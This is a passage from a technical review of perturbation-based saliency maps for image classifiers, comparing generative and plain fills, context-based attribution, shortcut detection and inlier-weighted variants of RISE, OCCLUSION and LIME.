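| FIDO, average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| FIDO, blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| FIDO, random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| FIDO, Local | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| FIDO, VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| FIDO, CA | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's method | 47.8% | 0.076 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.9% | 0.433 |
| Fixed box in the centre | 46.9% | 0.414 |
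| Labelled box | 0.0% | 0.392 |

Of the six fills, CA has the best saliency metric but the worst localisation error, and a fixed box in the middle of the picture locates the object better than CA does. Very small CA maps could explain these results. A box around a heron's head lies wholly inside the labelled box but overlaps too little of it to count as a hit. Chang and colleagues, like Petsiuk and colleagues, object to judging maps by hand-drawn boxes, and one of Chang and colleagues' own maps for a tench, a fish, marked part of the net around it.

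The saliency metric is better evidence for CA because it is computed on crops of real pixels, without the generator. But it rewards small boxes, and enlarging a crop itself changes the image. The comparison also disadvantages Grad-CAM and the other gradient maps, because Chang and colleagues had tuned the thresholds for those maps to minimise localisation error.

The removal test is weaker evidence. On 1,533 correctly classified images, Chang and colleagues replaced pixels in order of saliency and counted how many it took to lower the log-odds by a given percentage. Their best method, FIDO with CA, needed the fewest pixels, but the test may have favored it because they also used CA to fill the removed pixels, to keep the images natural. They acknowledge this and reply that the Local and VAE fills also beat the three plain ones. This helps only a little, because the Local and VAE fills also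 continue the surroundings, as CA does.

A further experiment on 1,000 images separates the effect of the fill from that of the search. Meaningful Perturbation, which Fong and Vedaldi published in 2017, optimises a single mask with values between 0 and 1 and hides pixels by blurring. It scored 1.097 on the saliency metric. FIDO scored 0.763 with the same blur and −0.092 with the CA generator. Meaningful Perturbation with CA scored between 0.535 and 1.426, depending on the threshold that turned the mask into hidden and visible pixels. CA therefore helped much more when the search used nearly binary masks.

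### Putting a generator into existing methods

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen changed little about the masking methods except the fill. They used the same CA generator, which they call DeepFill-v1, in OCCLUSION (a sliding square), LIME, and MP2, their simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation. MP2 grows its mask two cells at a time until the class probability falls to chance. They tested 2,000 correctly classified photographs from each of ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes. For each collection, they used a ResNet-50 and a generator trained on that collection.

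In one of their examples, a photograph of a freight car had a class probability of 0.832. Greying out part of the car lowered it to 0.391, but greying out random pieces of the background, with the car in plain view, lowered it to 0.003. LIME would have to attribute this second drop to the background.

| Method | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion score, ImageNet | Deletion score, Places365 |
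|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square, grey | 41.9% | 0.1996 | 0.2560 |
| Sliding square, generated | 38.95% | 0.1769 | 0.1944 |
| LIME, grey | 28.05% | 0.1355 | 0.1919 |
| LIME, generated | 26.55% | 0.1171 | 0.1582 |
| MP2, blurred | 24.4% | 0.1530 | 0.1980 |
| MP2, generated | 24.03% | 0.1311 | 0.1871 |
| FIDO, CA | 27.9% | 0.1638 | 0.1987 |

The generated fill improved every pair. For localisation with MP2, the gain was about seven of the 2,000 images, which could easily be chance. The deletion scores are more persuasive, because that test sets pixels to zero, which was grey for these classifiers, so any bias should have favoured the maps made with grey. In Agarwal and Nguyen's table, LIME with generated fills had the best deletion score on both collections, although their text says MP2 with generated fills did. On the saliency metric, the generator helped the sliding square and MP2 but made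 no difference to LIME.

Of 100,000 LIME images with hidden regions filled in grey, the classifier put 20.5% into just three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a fungus with ragged grey caps. When the regions were filled with generated content instead, the predictions spread almost evenly over the classes. Covering a 53-pixel square entirely outside the object changed the class probability by 0.09 on average with a grey fill and by 0.04 with a generated one. Both findings are consistent with the complaint that a plain fill itself affects the classifier's output.

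Agarwal and Nguyen disagree with Chang and colleagues about the objective. Preservation hides most of the image, so the generator must fill in the background from the object alone, which its training did not prepare it for. When they tried this on 50 photographs of birds, the generator put feathers and beaks in the background. When they hid the bird instead, the generator usually filled its outline with a believable empty scene. They attribute MP2's better scores to its deletion objective. But MP2 with an ordinary blur already beats FIDO in the table, so neither the generator nor its trouble with backgrounds can explain the whole gap. The two methods also differ in how they search. Both objections may be right, since Chang and colleagues are concerned with how the classifier responds to strange pixels, and Agarwal and Nguyen with what the generator produces from too little context.

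FIDO's localisation error is 27.9% in Agarwal and Nguyen's evaluation and 57.0% in Chang and colleagues'. Agarwal and Nguyen chose the best threshold for each method on separate images and tested only on photographs that the classifier labelled correctly. Chang and colleagues kept FIDO's threshold at 0.5 and tested on all the validation images. Much of FIDO's apparently poor localisation may therefore come from the choice of threshold.

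Lindl, Chaves and Garreau repeated the experiment with LIME and a newer generator, LaMa, in *Inpainting Insights*. They began with a photograph of a sticking plaster in which eight plain fills, from black to various averages of nearby colours, all failed to rank the plaster first. LIME with LaMa ranked it first. On 100 random ImageNet images, the mean saliency metric was −1.625 for ordinary LIME, −1.744 for LIME with DeepFill and −1.816 for LIME with LaMa. The last two are the best of four settings each, and the scores varied far more between images than between methods. (They took the best threshold for every image, so these numbers are not comparable with FIDO's.)

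To measure realism, they compared the internal features that InceptionV3, the classifier being explained, computes for real and for filled images. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for LIME's plain colours and 56.5 for DeepFill. By this measure, a context fill can be further from real photographs than a flat patch. A small distance doesn't prove that an explanation is good, because a generator that restored every photograph perfectly would score close to zero.

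It is unclear whether generated fills make LIME more repeatable. Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME five times with 500 masked images each, and the rank correlation between the maps was 0.573 with grey fills and 0.667 with generated ones. Lindl and colleagues ran it ten times and measured agreement on the ten most important superpixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary LIME scored 0.889, compared with 0.852 when LaMa generated the fills and 0.723 when DeepFill did. They suspect that generated fills add variation because what appears in one superpixel depends on which others are hidden. The two experiments also used different classifiers and measures, and Agarwal and Nguyen found that ordinary LIME was more repeatable on birds and on medium-sized objects.

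### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. It can usually produce a more convincing scene than older generators. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) reports that newer masking methods rely on such models. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses one, Stable Diffusion, to examine a program that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska. The program is a detector, which draws boxes around objects, and the explanation scores whole seals or backgrounds instead of pixels.

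The detector found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40 in 44 of 76 test images. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cut out these seals along their outlines and used a text prompt to have Stable Diffusion fill the gaps with a natural background. The detector then found nothing in 36 of the 44 images but still detected a seal in the other eight. They report a mean confidence of 0.108 for those eight, which is below the 0.40 threshold. This figure would make sense if it were an average over all 44 images, with the 36 that had no detection counted as zero. The mean for the eight would then be about 0.59, not far below the original 0.696.

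They conclude that the detector relies on the seal's shape, but removing the animal also removes its colour and texture, so the experiment shows only that the detector usually needs the seal. In a second experiment they kept the seals and placed them on 15 kinds of generated background. Only 42 of 660 composites lost their detections, so the detector can't depend much on ice and water. The loss was highest on beaches, at 31.8%. These composites resemble the marginal draw of the previous section more than a context fill, because the model generated the backgrounds on a blank canvas, without the seals as input.

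Aghakishiyeva and colleagues also asked Stable Diffusion to replace the seals with boats. It produced a plausible boat in 20 images and removed the seal without adding a boat in the other 24. The detector classified half of the boats as seals. They infer that the detector confuses the outlines and textures of boats and seals. Another possibility is that the boats took a seal's outline from the hole they filled.

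*Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) also uses diffusion, but for vision-language models, which take images as input and answer in words. It scores each object by how much the meaning of a model's description changes after a generator removes that object from the scene. The main experiments used Nano Banana 2, a diffusion-based generator.

### How context fills go wrong

The generator sometimes reconstructs the masked object. Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips in a photograph, but the mask missed thin slivers along their edges, and LaMa reconstructed the fruit from them. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so LIME would have assigned the rose hips little importance. Enlarging the mask by eight pixels hid the slivers, and both the fruit and the confidence disappeared. But the larger masks overlap, so hiding one superpixel also hides part of its neighbours,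 which makes their scores less distinct. The saliency metric was best with an enlargement of three pixels and worse at five and eight.

Enlarging the mask doesn't help if the hidden part can be inferred from the rest of the object, as with the heron's beak in the previous section. This failure is easy to see in the filled pictures but not in the map. In one check, Chang and colleagues hid random pixels in 1,000 images and treated a high probability for the original class as a sign of a good fill. A fill that restored the hidden part would score well on this check.

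In work on breast cancer, *IBO* (2024) trained a diffusion model only on normal tissue and used its fills to test saliency maps. Because its training images contained no tumours, the model is unlikely to restore one. Its fills show how the classifier would respond if the tissue were healthy, rather than estimating what the hidden region would contain under the classifier's training distribution. The response to healthy tissue may be more useful to know when examining a scan.

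A generator can also add a new object to the image, such as the feathers and beaks in Agarwal and Nguyen's backgrounds. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) limited fills to half of the image in its tests because larger fills often added another object. An added object from a different class lowers the heron's probability and makes the hidden region look more important than it was, while one from the same class makes the region look less important.

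Content invented by the generator is a particular problem for the preservation objective, which looks for the fewest pixels that keep the classifier's output high after filling. A patch of plumage would satisfy this objective very well if the generator added more plumage around it. FIDO's maps may be compact partly because the generator supplies the rest of the bird. FIDO's good result on the saliency metric is evidence against this explanation, since the metric involves no filling. That evidence is limited, however, because the metric uses a crop containing every pixel in the box, not only those that FIDO kept.

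More generally, the map depends on what the generator has learnt. *Activation-Deactivation* objects that a generative fill adds a second black box to the classifier being explained. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) similarly argues that when an image is altered to change a classifier's answer, it is hard to tell whether the alteration reflects the classifier, the generator's biases or the optimisation. LaMa was trained on photographs of scenes and of celebrities' faces, and Stable Diffusion fails to capture some of ImageNet's finer classes, so both are biased in how they fill a hole in an ImageNet photograph.

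The natural check is to change the generator and see whether the map changes. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* removed the same objects from 1,306 scenes again, using a GAN instead of the diffusion model, and the differences between people's and models' descriptions remained. This is good evidence for the overall finding, though individual scores could still have changed, and the two generators may share a bias. According to the same paper, Nano Banana 2 may also alter parts of the picture outside the mask, in which case the change in output is not due to the hidden object alone.

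Many implementations also omit the averaging in FIDO's formula. Suppose that the classifier gives "heron" a probability of 0.80 with half of the plausible fills and 0.40 with the other half. The correct average is 0.60, but a method that uses one fill will report either 0.80 or 0.40. LaMa always returns the same fill for a given image and mask. With the VAE, Chang and colleagues found that the model's average reconstruction worked better than random draws, and Aghakishiyeva and colleagues fixed the random seed. In one of their photographs, two fills looked much alike, but one led to no detection and the other to a detection with confidence 0.45. Using several fills for each mask would have shown how much the result varied, but it would have taken several times as much computation.

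### The cost in time

FIDO took about one minute per image on a single GPU in 2018, while prediction difference analysis took 20 to 70 minutes on 2017 hardware. Using a generator is practical for FIDO because it needs only 300 batches of fills. DeepFill took 0.2 seconds per fill on Agarwal and Nguyen's GPU, so filling the 66 × 66 positions of their sliding square one by one would take around 15 minutes. On a much newer GPU, Lindl and colleagues made a complete LIME map in 4.4 seconds with plain colours, about 9 with DeepFill and about 12 with LaMa.

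Diffusion takes far more computation. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues cite a figure of five days for Stable Diffusion to generate 50,000 images on one A100, a data-centre GPU, or 8.6 seconds per image. At that rate, the 1,000 fills for an ordinary LIME map would take nearly two and a half hours. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues recommend diffusion-based explanations for checking a model before use and for investigating its failures, and expect faster generators to make routine use possible. Lindl and colleagues chose LaMa over a diffusion model because it takes less computation, although the Aghakishiyeva team had tried LaMa on their seal images and often got unrealistic or incomplete fills.

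## Finding which surroundings support a prediction

Suppose a map of the heron photograph highlights the reeds. The reeds may be useful context that will still appear with herons when the classifier is in use. They may be an accident of the dataset, for example because a photographer took most of the heron pictures at a favourite pond. Or the classifier may hardly use the reeds, and the highlight may be an artefact of the explanation method. An accurate map looks the same in the first two cases, because the classifier relies on the reeds in both. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of where the classifier will be used.

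The tap above a sink is an example of useful context. In *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues extend RISE to object detectors with a method called D-RISE. They typically run the detector on 5,000 randomly masked copies of an image and weight each mask by how well the closest detection in that copy matches the original in position and class. In one photograph, the map for a sink highlighted the tap, which lay outside the detected box. When they aligned and averaged the maps for all detected sinks, saliency was again high above the sink. They then realised that the dataset's annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink. Most sinks have taps, so relying on the tap will rarely cause the detector to make mistakes.

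*Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that labelled a cow as a horse. The saliency map highlighted part of the surroundings, and the network labelled the cow correctly once the surroundings were removed. Hoyer and colleagues attribute the mistake to the training images, in which horses happened to stand on roads more often than cows did.

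### When hiding one patch changes nothing

Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications*, call a classifier saturated when its evidence is so redundant that hiding one patch hardly changes the output. They made three copies of a photograph of two zebras, removing a zebra's head from one copy and part of a body from each of the others. AlexNet gave "zebra" a probability of 0.9999 every time. DenseNet's output changed the most among five classifiers. It was originally 0.9805, and it fell by 0.0094 without the head and rose by 0.0095 without one of the body parts.

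Saturation can also make the background look important. In a photograph of a tiger, prediction difference analysis highlighted the grass. Gu and Tresp suggest that hiding part of the tiger barely changed the output, while hiding some grass lowered it slightly. If the software scales its colours to the highest score in each map, a drop of 0.01 in one map can look as striking as a drop of 0.5 in another. Interpreting the highlight therefore requires knowing the size of the drop.

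Gu and Tresp illustrate the problem with three binary features and a classifier that returns the largest of them. On the input (1,1,0) the output is 1, and hiding any single feature leaves it at 1, so all three features score zero. This can happen even when the features are uncorrelated, because either of the first two is enough to make the output 1.

Their alternative, contextual prediction difference analysis, keeps one patch and hides everything else:

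1. Run the classifier on the whole image to get $f(x)$.
2. Run it on patch $i$ alone to get $f(x_i)$.
3. Credit the difference, $R_{\setminus i}=f(x)-f(x_i)$, to the patch's context, meaning all the other patches, including those that show the object.
4. Divide this credit equally among the other patches.
5. Repeat for every patch and add up the shares that each one receives.

With $n$ patches, the score of patch $i$ is

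$$r_i=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_{\setminus j}=f(x)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}f(x_j)$$

In the example with three features, the first feature alone gives an output of 1, so its context gets no credit. The same is true of the second. The third alone gives 0, so the first two share a credit of 1, and the final scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. (This treats hidden features as zeros. If each hidden feature were equally likely to be 0 or 1, the scores would be 0.125, 0.125 and 0.)

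The right-hand side of the formula shows, as Gu and Tresp acknowledge, that the patches rank in the order of $f(x_i)$, the classifier's output for each patch shown alone. They prefer the longer calculation because they want to identify evidence against a class, and $f(x_i)$ can't be negative. In an invented example, the classifier gives a photograph of a heron beside a boat only 0.30 for "heron", and we divide the photograph into four patches.

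| Patch | Output for "heron" on the patch alone | Credit to the other three | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.95 | −0.65 | 0.08 |
| Legs | 0.60 | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| Reeds | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.22 |
| Boat | 0.01 | 0.29 | −0.23 |

The boat gets a negative score, as it should if it causes the low output. But the reeds score almost the same, although they don't compete with the heron. The legs also score below zero, even though the classifier gives "heron" twice the probability for the legs as for the whole picture. Gu and Tresp note that irrelevant features receive similar negative values. With more than a thousand patches, the formula's scores differ by less than 0.001, so nearly all have the same sign, and their ranking is more informative than the sign.

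In principle, $f(x_i)$ is an average over everything that could surround the patch. In practice, Gu and Tresp cut out a patch 20 pixels wide and enlarge it to the classifier's full input width of 224 pixels. They take the patch from the original photograph to reduce blur. Moving the patch five pixels at a time requires about 1,700 runs of the classifier. A map for VGG16 took 43 seconds, compared with 87 minutes for ordinary prediction difference analysis.

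The enlarged patches contain no grey areas, seams or generated objects, but they may still be out of distribution. Each shows 0.8% of the image, while the random crops used to train ImageNet classifiers commonly cover at least 8%. A close-up of zebra stripes may resemble a training image, but a close-up of sky or of one edge of a boat probably doesn't. Gu and Tresp assume that the classifier is insensitive to scale and position, and advise against using the method on classifiers of centred digits.

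They also tested the maps by covering the most salient point in each of 1,000 images with a 9 × 9 square of the average colour. Covering the points their method chose lowered the log-odds more than covering those chosen by LIME or ordinary prediction difference analysis. This is some evidence for their method, but the test covers one small patch with a plain colour, and the paper itself argues that hiding a small part of the image often changes little and that preset fills can introduce new features.

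Another limitation is that the method measures what each patch supports by itself, so reeds that support the prediction only when a bird is also visible will score low.

### A map checked against a known bias

Grid saliency keeps the object in view and tests what its surroundings add. Hoyer and colleagues designed it for semantic segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. They fill everything outside the object with a constant colour, then search for the smallest part of the surroundings that restores the original prediction:

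$$M^*=\arg\min_M\;\lambda\lVert M\rVert_1+\frac{\big\lVert R\odot\max\!\big(f_c(x)-f_c(x_{R,M}),\,0\big)\big\rVert_1}{\lVert R\rVert_1}$$

Here $R$ marks the object, $M$ marks the surroundings to reveal, and $x_{R,M}$ is the image with only these two visible. The first term penalises the revealed area. The second is the average loss of confidence in class $c$ over the object's pixels. If the object alone is enough for the prediction, the best map is empty.

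The search might reveal some background only because this removes the unfamiliar constant colour, and the map would then make the network appear to rely on context when it doesn't. Checking for such errors requires a network whose reliance on context is known.

Hoyer and colleagues made a dataset by placing handwritten digits on textured backgrounds, in grey images 64 pixels wide. The upper and lower halves of each background have different textures. In the unbiased version of the dataset, every texture is equally likely with every digit. In the strongly biased version, one texture appears if and only if a certain digit is present. In the weakly biased version, the texture always appears with that digit but sometimes appears with other digits too. The researchers combined each of the ten digits with five textures, which gave 50 datasets for each strength of bias.

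A test on unbiased images confirmed that the networks had learnt the bias. Those trained on biased images segmented the biased digit less accurately, and accuracy fell further when the bias was strong. Grid saliency marked clearly more background for the biased digits than for the others, even when the bias was weak. More than 90% of the background saliency fell in the half with the biased texture. For three gradient-based methods, the share was about 50%, the same as guessing.

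This is good evidence that the constant fill did little harm here. It is less clear whether this holds for photographs, where the relevant context may be much smaller than half of the background. The comparison also included no other masking method. The D-RISE experiments use a smaller planted bias, a blue dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's box in the training images. When Petsiuk and colleagues moved the dot, the detector detected a hydrant in the background, and the map correctly highlighted the dot. But they show this only in examples, without a localisation score.

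Hoyer and colleagues also applied grid saliency to 500 street scenes from Cityscapes. When the network correctly labelled a rider, 22% of the saliency in the surroundings fell on bicycles, compared with 10% when it mistook a rider for a pedestrian. For pedestrians, the share was 3% when the network labelled them correctly and 18% when it mistook them for riders. A bicycle is reasonable evidence for a rider in most scenes, but the association can occasionally mislead the network. In one picture, it labelled a pedestrian's upper body as a rider, and the map highlighted the arms and the handles of a pushchair.

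### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels a classifier needs to keep its prediction confident when the average colour replaces the rest. The search repeatedly removes the pixel whose loss reduces the confidence least. For large images, it uses gradients to remove many pixels at once.

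CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. With only 5% of each image's pixels, or about 51, the classifier ResNet20 was right on 92.48% of the images, compared with 92.52% when it had the full images. Four people got 19.2% of the reduced images right. On ImageNet, the classifier Inception v3 needed an average of 9% of the pixels to be at least 90% confident, and many of these pixels lay outside the object. They traced the plate and table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and were in the sky for a traffic light.

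These results might reflect only how the classifier responds to images that are 95% plain colour. To test this, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on the remnants alone. These networks reached 92.49% accuracy on the remnants of test images, while networks trained and tested on randomly chosen pixels reached about 50%. They conclude that the remnants contain real statistical patterns of the dataset.

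One weakness of this argument is that a network with access to the full image chose the pixels, and its choice may reveal the class it predicted. If it tends to keep one arrangement of pixels for ships and another for frogs, a new network can learn the arrangements. Carter and colleagues based the choice on the predicted class to avoid adding information about the true class, but the prediction is nearly always correct. The remnants also transferred badly between networks trained on full images. One ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy, while a second network of the same design classified them with 25.8% accuracy. The 50% accuracy reached with random pixels is better evidence that scattered pixels carry information, because no network chose those pixels.

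The ImageNet remnants clustered along the borders of the pictures, which Carter and colleagues interpret as heavy reliance on background. But the gradient search also favoured border pixels on CIFAR-10, where the slower search found different pixels. One cluster along the bottom border came from how the slower search broke ties. All the remnants are sufficient for the prediction with this fill, but an image may contain many sufficient sets of pixels, and the search doesn't establish which of them the classifier uses on the whole photograph.

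Even so, the study is a good reason not to judge a map by how well it covers the object. Carter and colleagues warn that methods designed to match human expectations may make a flawed classifier look sound. For example, FIDO's bias toward smooth masks would hide a classifier's reliance on scattered pixels.

### Highlights that come from the explanation method

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a highlighted watermark is evidence that a network uses it as a shortcut. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third on none. The network trained on the uneven watermarks clearly relied on them, since the chance that it ranked a random dog above a random cat fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when watermarks became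 equally common in both classes.

The maps hardly reflected this difference. Five methods based on gradients or on passing scores backwards through the network gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance, whichever training set was used. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or equally common in both classes during training explained at most 3%.

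Some of the methods seem to respond largely to the size of the input numbers. When Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the brightness scale reversed, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, these methods gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it, even though the pictures and the accuracy had barely changed. This counts against one possible defence of the maps, that they correctly highlight an uninformative watermark because the network can use it to work out what lies beneath. The study included no masking methods.

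Maps made from a network's internal activations can also mislead. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and mixes information between them. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) reports that hiding the object reduced the activation of background patches by 52 to 53 points, which suggests that these patches carried information about the object. Masking pixels in the image avoids this problem because it removes them before the network mixes information between patches.

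Diffusion classifiers can be misread in a different way. They choose the label that lets a diffusion model reconstruct the image with the least error, so an error that is equally large for every label has no effect on the choice. A map of the difference in error between two labels would therefore be more relevant than a map of the error itself. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) finds that the error concentrates on the background even in ordinary images and infers that background dominates the decision, but this does not follow if the background error is the same for every label.

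### Changing the background

The most direct way to check whether a highlighted background supports a prediction is to change the background and keep the object, as Aghakishiyeva and colleagues did with their seals. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) did this without a saliency map, using videos that combine a person performing one action with the background of another. It gave CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the middle frame of each video and 400 possible labels. CLIP chose the background's action 15.07% of the time and the person's action 4.32% of the time. A still frame may not show the action clearly, and composites can have visible seams, but neither problem explains why CLIP chose the background's action more often.

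A fall in accuracy on new backgrounds doesn't prove that the background caused each error. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, therefore computed saliency maps for images with new backgrounds. Their method groups similar patches, blocks CLIP from using each group in turn, and measures how much the match between image and label weakens. No pixels change, so nothing has to be filled in, although CLIP's training didn't prepare it for blocked patches either. They classified an error as background-driven if the map for the wrong label overlapped mainly with the background.

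They first examined CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set meant to have unusual backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set, but backgrounds caused a similar share of the errors in each, at 6.23% and 7.26%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the share was 9.1%. Confusion between similar animals was far more common.

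They then used an image generator to place objects from 33 classes on 20 kinds of background. Accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Across 18 versions of CLIP and related models, between 14% and 36% of the errors on these images were background-driven. When they also made the objects smaller, this rose to between 28% and 51%.

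These percentages probably understate how much the models rely on background. They leave out correct predictions based on background, such as a water ouzel that CLIP recognised by the surrounding water. They may also miss errors caused by the absence of familiar surroundings. If a model labels a heron in a living room "crane" because there are no reeds, the map for "crane" may highlight the bird, in which case the error won't count as background-driven. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) points out that a map falling on the object doesn't prove that the model relies on the object.

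Any single photograph may be unusual, so it also helps to combine maps from many photographs. Averaging works for a watermark that is always in the same corner, but it assumes a fixed position, so *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) instead groups maps with similar patterns. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up saliency by labelled segment, which can reveal a shortcut that moves around or appears in only a few images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks blocks of the image by importance and uses permutation tests to compare the rankings of different models. Combining maps reduces the influence of unusual photographs, but not of a bias in the explanation method. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the maps would have highlighted the watermark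 in thousands of images, even for the network trained without watermarks.

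## Weighting masked images by their affinity to the training data

A method can keep a plain grey fill, rather than look for a better one, and account for how unlike the training data each masked image is when it combines the classifier's outputs. Qiu and colleagues do this for RISE, OCCLUSION and LIME. Their main concern is that the classifier may be overconfident on unusual images, which ordinary saliency methods don't correct for.

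### What the classifier's probability leaves out

A standard classifier divides its probability among the classes as if every input came from the training distribution. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, make this assumption explicit. If $d_{\text{in}}$ means that image $x$ comes from the training distribution, then

$$p(c\mid d_{\text{in}},x)=\frac{p(c,d_{\text{in}}\mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}}\mid x)}$$

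The left-hand side is the classifier's output. Suppose an image has a probability of only 0.10 of coming from the training distribution, and 0.09 of both coming from it and showing a heron. The classifier then outputs 0.09/0.10 = 0.90 for "heron". This confidence is high because the joint probability is divided by 0.10, which the output doesn't show.

Qiu and colleagues multiply it back in. For a masked image $P$,

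$$p(c,d_{\text{in}}\mid P)=p(c\mid d_{\text{in}},P)\;p(d_{\text{in}}\mid P)$$

The classifier supplies the first factor. A separate detector estimates the second with an inlier score, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the masked image fits the training distribution. The saliency method then combines the products of the two factors instead of the classifier's outputs alone.

### A detector trained only on ordinary images

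One could train the detector on examples of ordinary and strange images, but there are far too many kinds of strange image to cover, and a detector trained on some of them may miss the rest. Hsu and colleagues need only the ordinary training images and their class labels. They change the last step of a classifier so that the raw score for class $i$, before conversion to a probability, is a fraction:

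$$f_i(x)=\frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)},\qquad h_i(x)=\frac{w_i\cdot\phi(x)}{\lVert w_i\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features that the network computes just before its output, and $w_i$ is a vector of weights that it learns for class $i$. The numerator is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The denominator $g(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network also computes from the features.

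Training can raise the score of the right class by increasing $h_i$ or by decreasing $g$. For a typical heron, the features easily line up with the heron weights, so there is little need to lower $g$. For an unusual one, $h_i$ stays small, so the network lowers $g$ instead. Both numbers therefore tend to be low for unusual images. Hsu and colleagues want $h_i$ to behave like the joint probability of the class and $d_{\text{in}}$, and $g$ like the probability of $d_{\text{in}}$ alone, though they say the structure doesn't guarantee this. They detect unusual images using either $g$ or the highest $h_i$ over all classes.

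Qiu and colleagues adapt the cosine similarity. A raw similarity is hard to interpret, so they scale it between two reference points, the original image $I$ and an all-grey image $G$:

$$s(P)=\frac{h(P)-h(G)}{h(I)-h(G)}$$

Suppose the similarity is 0.8 for the original photograph and 0.2 for the grey image. A masked image with a similarity of 0.65 gets an inlier score of (0.65 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.75, and one with 0.35 gets 0.25.

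An inlier score of 0.75 means that the masked image is three quarters of the way from plain grey to the original in similarity. The score isn't the probability that the image comes from the training distribution, so its product with the classifier's output is only loosely a joint probability. The original always scores 1, even if it is an unusual photograph. The scale also depends on the photograph. Losing 0.05 in similarity lowers the score by 1/12 in this example, but would lower it by 1/2 if the original had a similarity of 0.5 and grey 0.4. If hiding a distracting boat made the picture more typical of herons, the score would exceed 1 unless it was capped.

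### Weighting instead of discarding

Detectors of this kind usually reject images that score below a threshold. Qiu and colleagues instead keep all the masked images and weight them. If a saliency method discarded the strangest ones, it would need a threshold. In the example, 0.2 would keep both masked images, 0.5 would keep one and 0.8 would keep neither, with no obvious reason to prefer any of the three. Discarding images would also leave gaps in an OCCLUSION map, where only a few squares cover each pixel, and would leave fewer of the RISE masks that hide the most.

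Hsu and colleagues' results give a further reason to weight images by their scores instead of discarding those below a cut-off. They trained a detector on photographs of 173 classes and tested it on sketches of the same classes. Its scores ranked the images fairly well, with a random photograph scoring higher than a random sketch 84.5% of the time. But a cut-off set to accept 95% of photographs rejected only 37.5% of the sketches.

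The same experiments give reason for caution about the ranking. The detector scored over 99% at separating photographs from random noise, but only 69.8% on photographs of classes missing from its training data, where an ordinary classifier's highest probability scored 75.1%. Hsu and colleagues did not test masked photographs, such as one with a grey square in it, which differ from both noise and photographs of new classes.

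### RISE+, OCCLUSION+ and LIME+

Where RISE averages the class probability over the masked images that show a pixel, RISE+ averages the products:

$$S(\lambda)\propto\sum_{i}p(c\mid P_i)\,s(P_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

Suppose the two masked images from the example have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for "heron", and inlier scores of 0.75 and 0.25. At each pixel $\lambda$ that the mask leaves visible, where $M_i(\lambda) = 1$, the first image's contribution to the map falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, and the second's falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The first image's contribution therefore goes from 1.5 times the second's to 4.5 times.

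RISE+ doesn't divide by the sum of the weights, as an ordinary weighted average does to give unreliable readings less influence on the result. A pixel visible only in the second image scores 0.15 in RISE+, but it would still score 0.6 in an ordinary weighted average because there is no other evidence about it. RISE+ therefore treats a strange image as evidence that its visible pixels don't matter, when the image may just be poor evidence of anything. The difference is smaller with thousands of random masks, since every pixel appears in both familiar and unfamiliar images, but it remains if some regions look strange wherever they are shown.

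The difference is more serious in OCCLUSION+, where the product is subtracted:

$$S(\lambda)=\sum_{j}\big(p(c\mid I)-p(c\mid P_j)\,s(P_j)\big)\,M_j(\lambda)$$

Here $M_j(\lambda)$ is 1 where the square covers the pixel, and the original image needs no correction because its inlier score is 1. Suppose the classifier gives the whole photograph a score of 0.92 for "heron". A grey square over the head lowers this to 0.60 and leaves a fairly natural picture. A square over the reeds barely changes the classifier's score, but the detector rates the resulting picture as very unnatural.

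| Square covers | Output for "heron" | Inlier score | OCCLUSION | OCCLUSION+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
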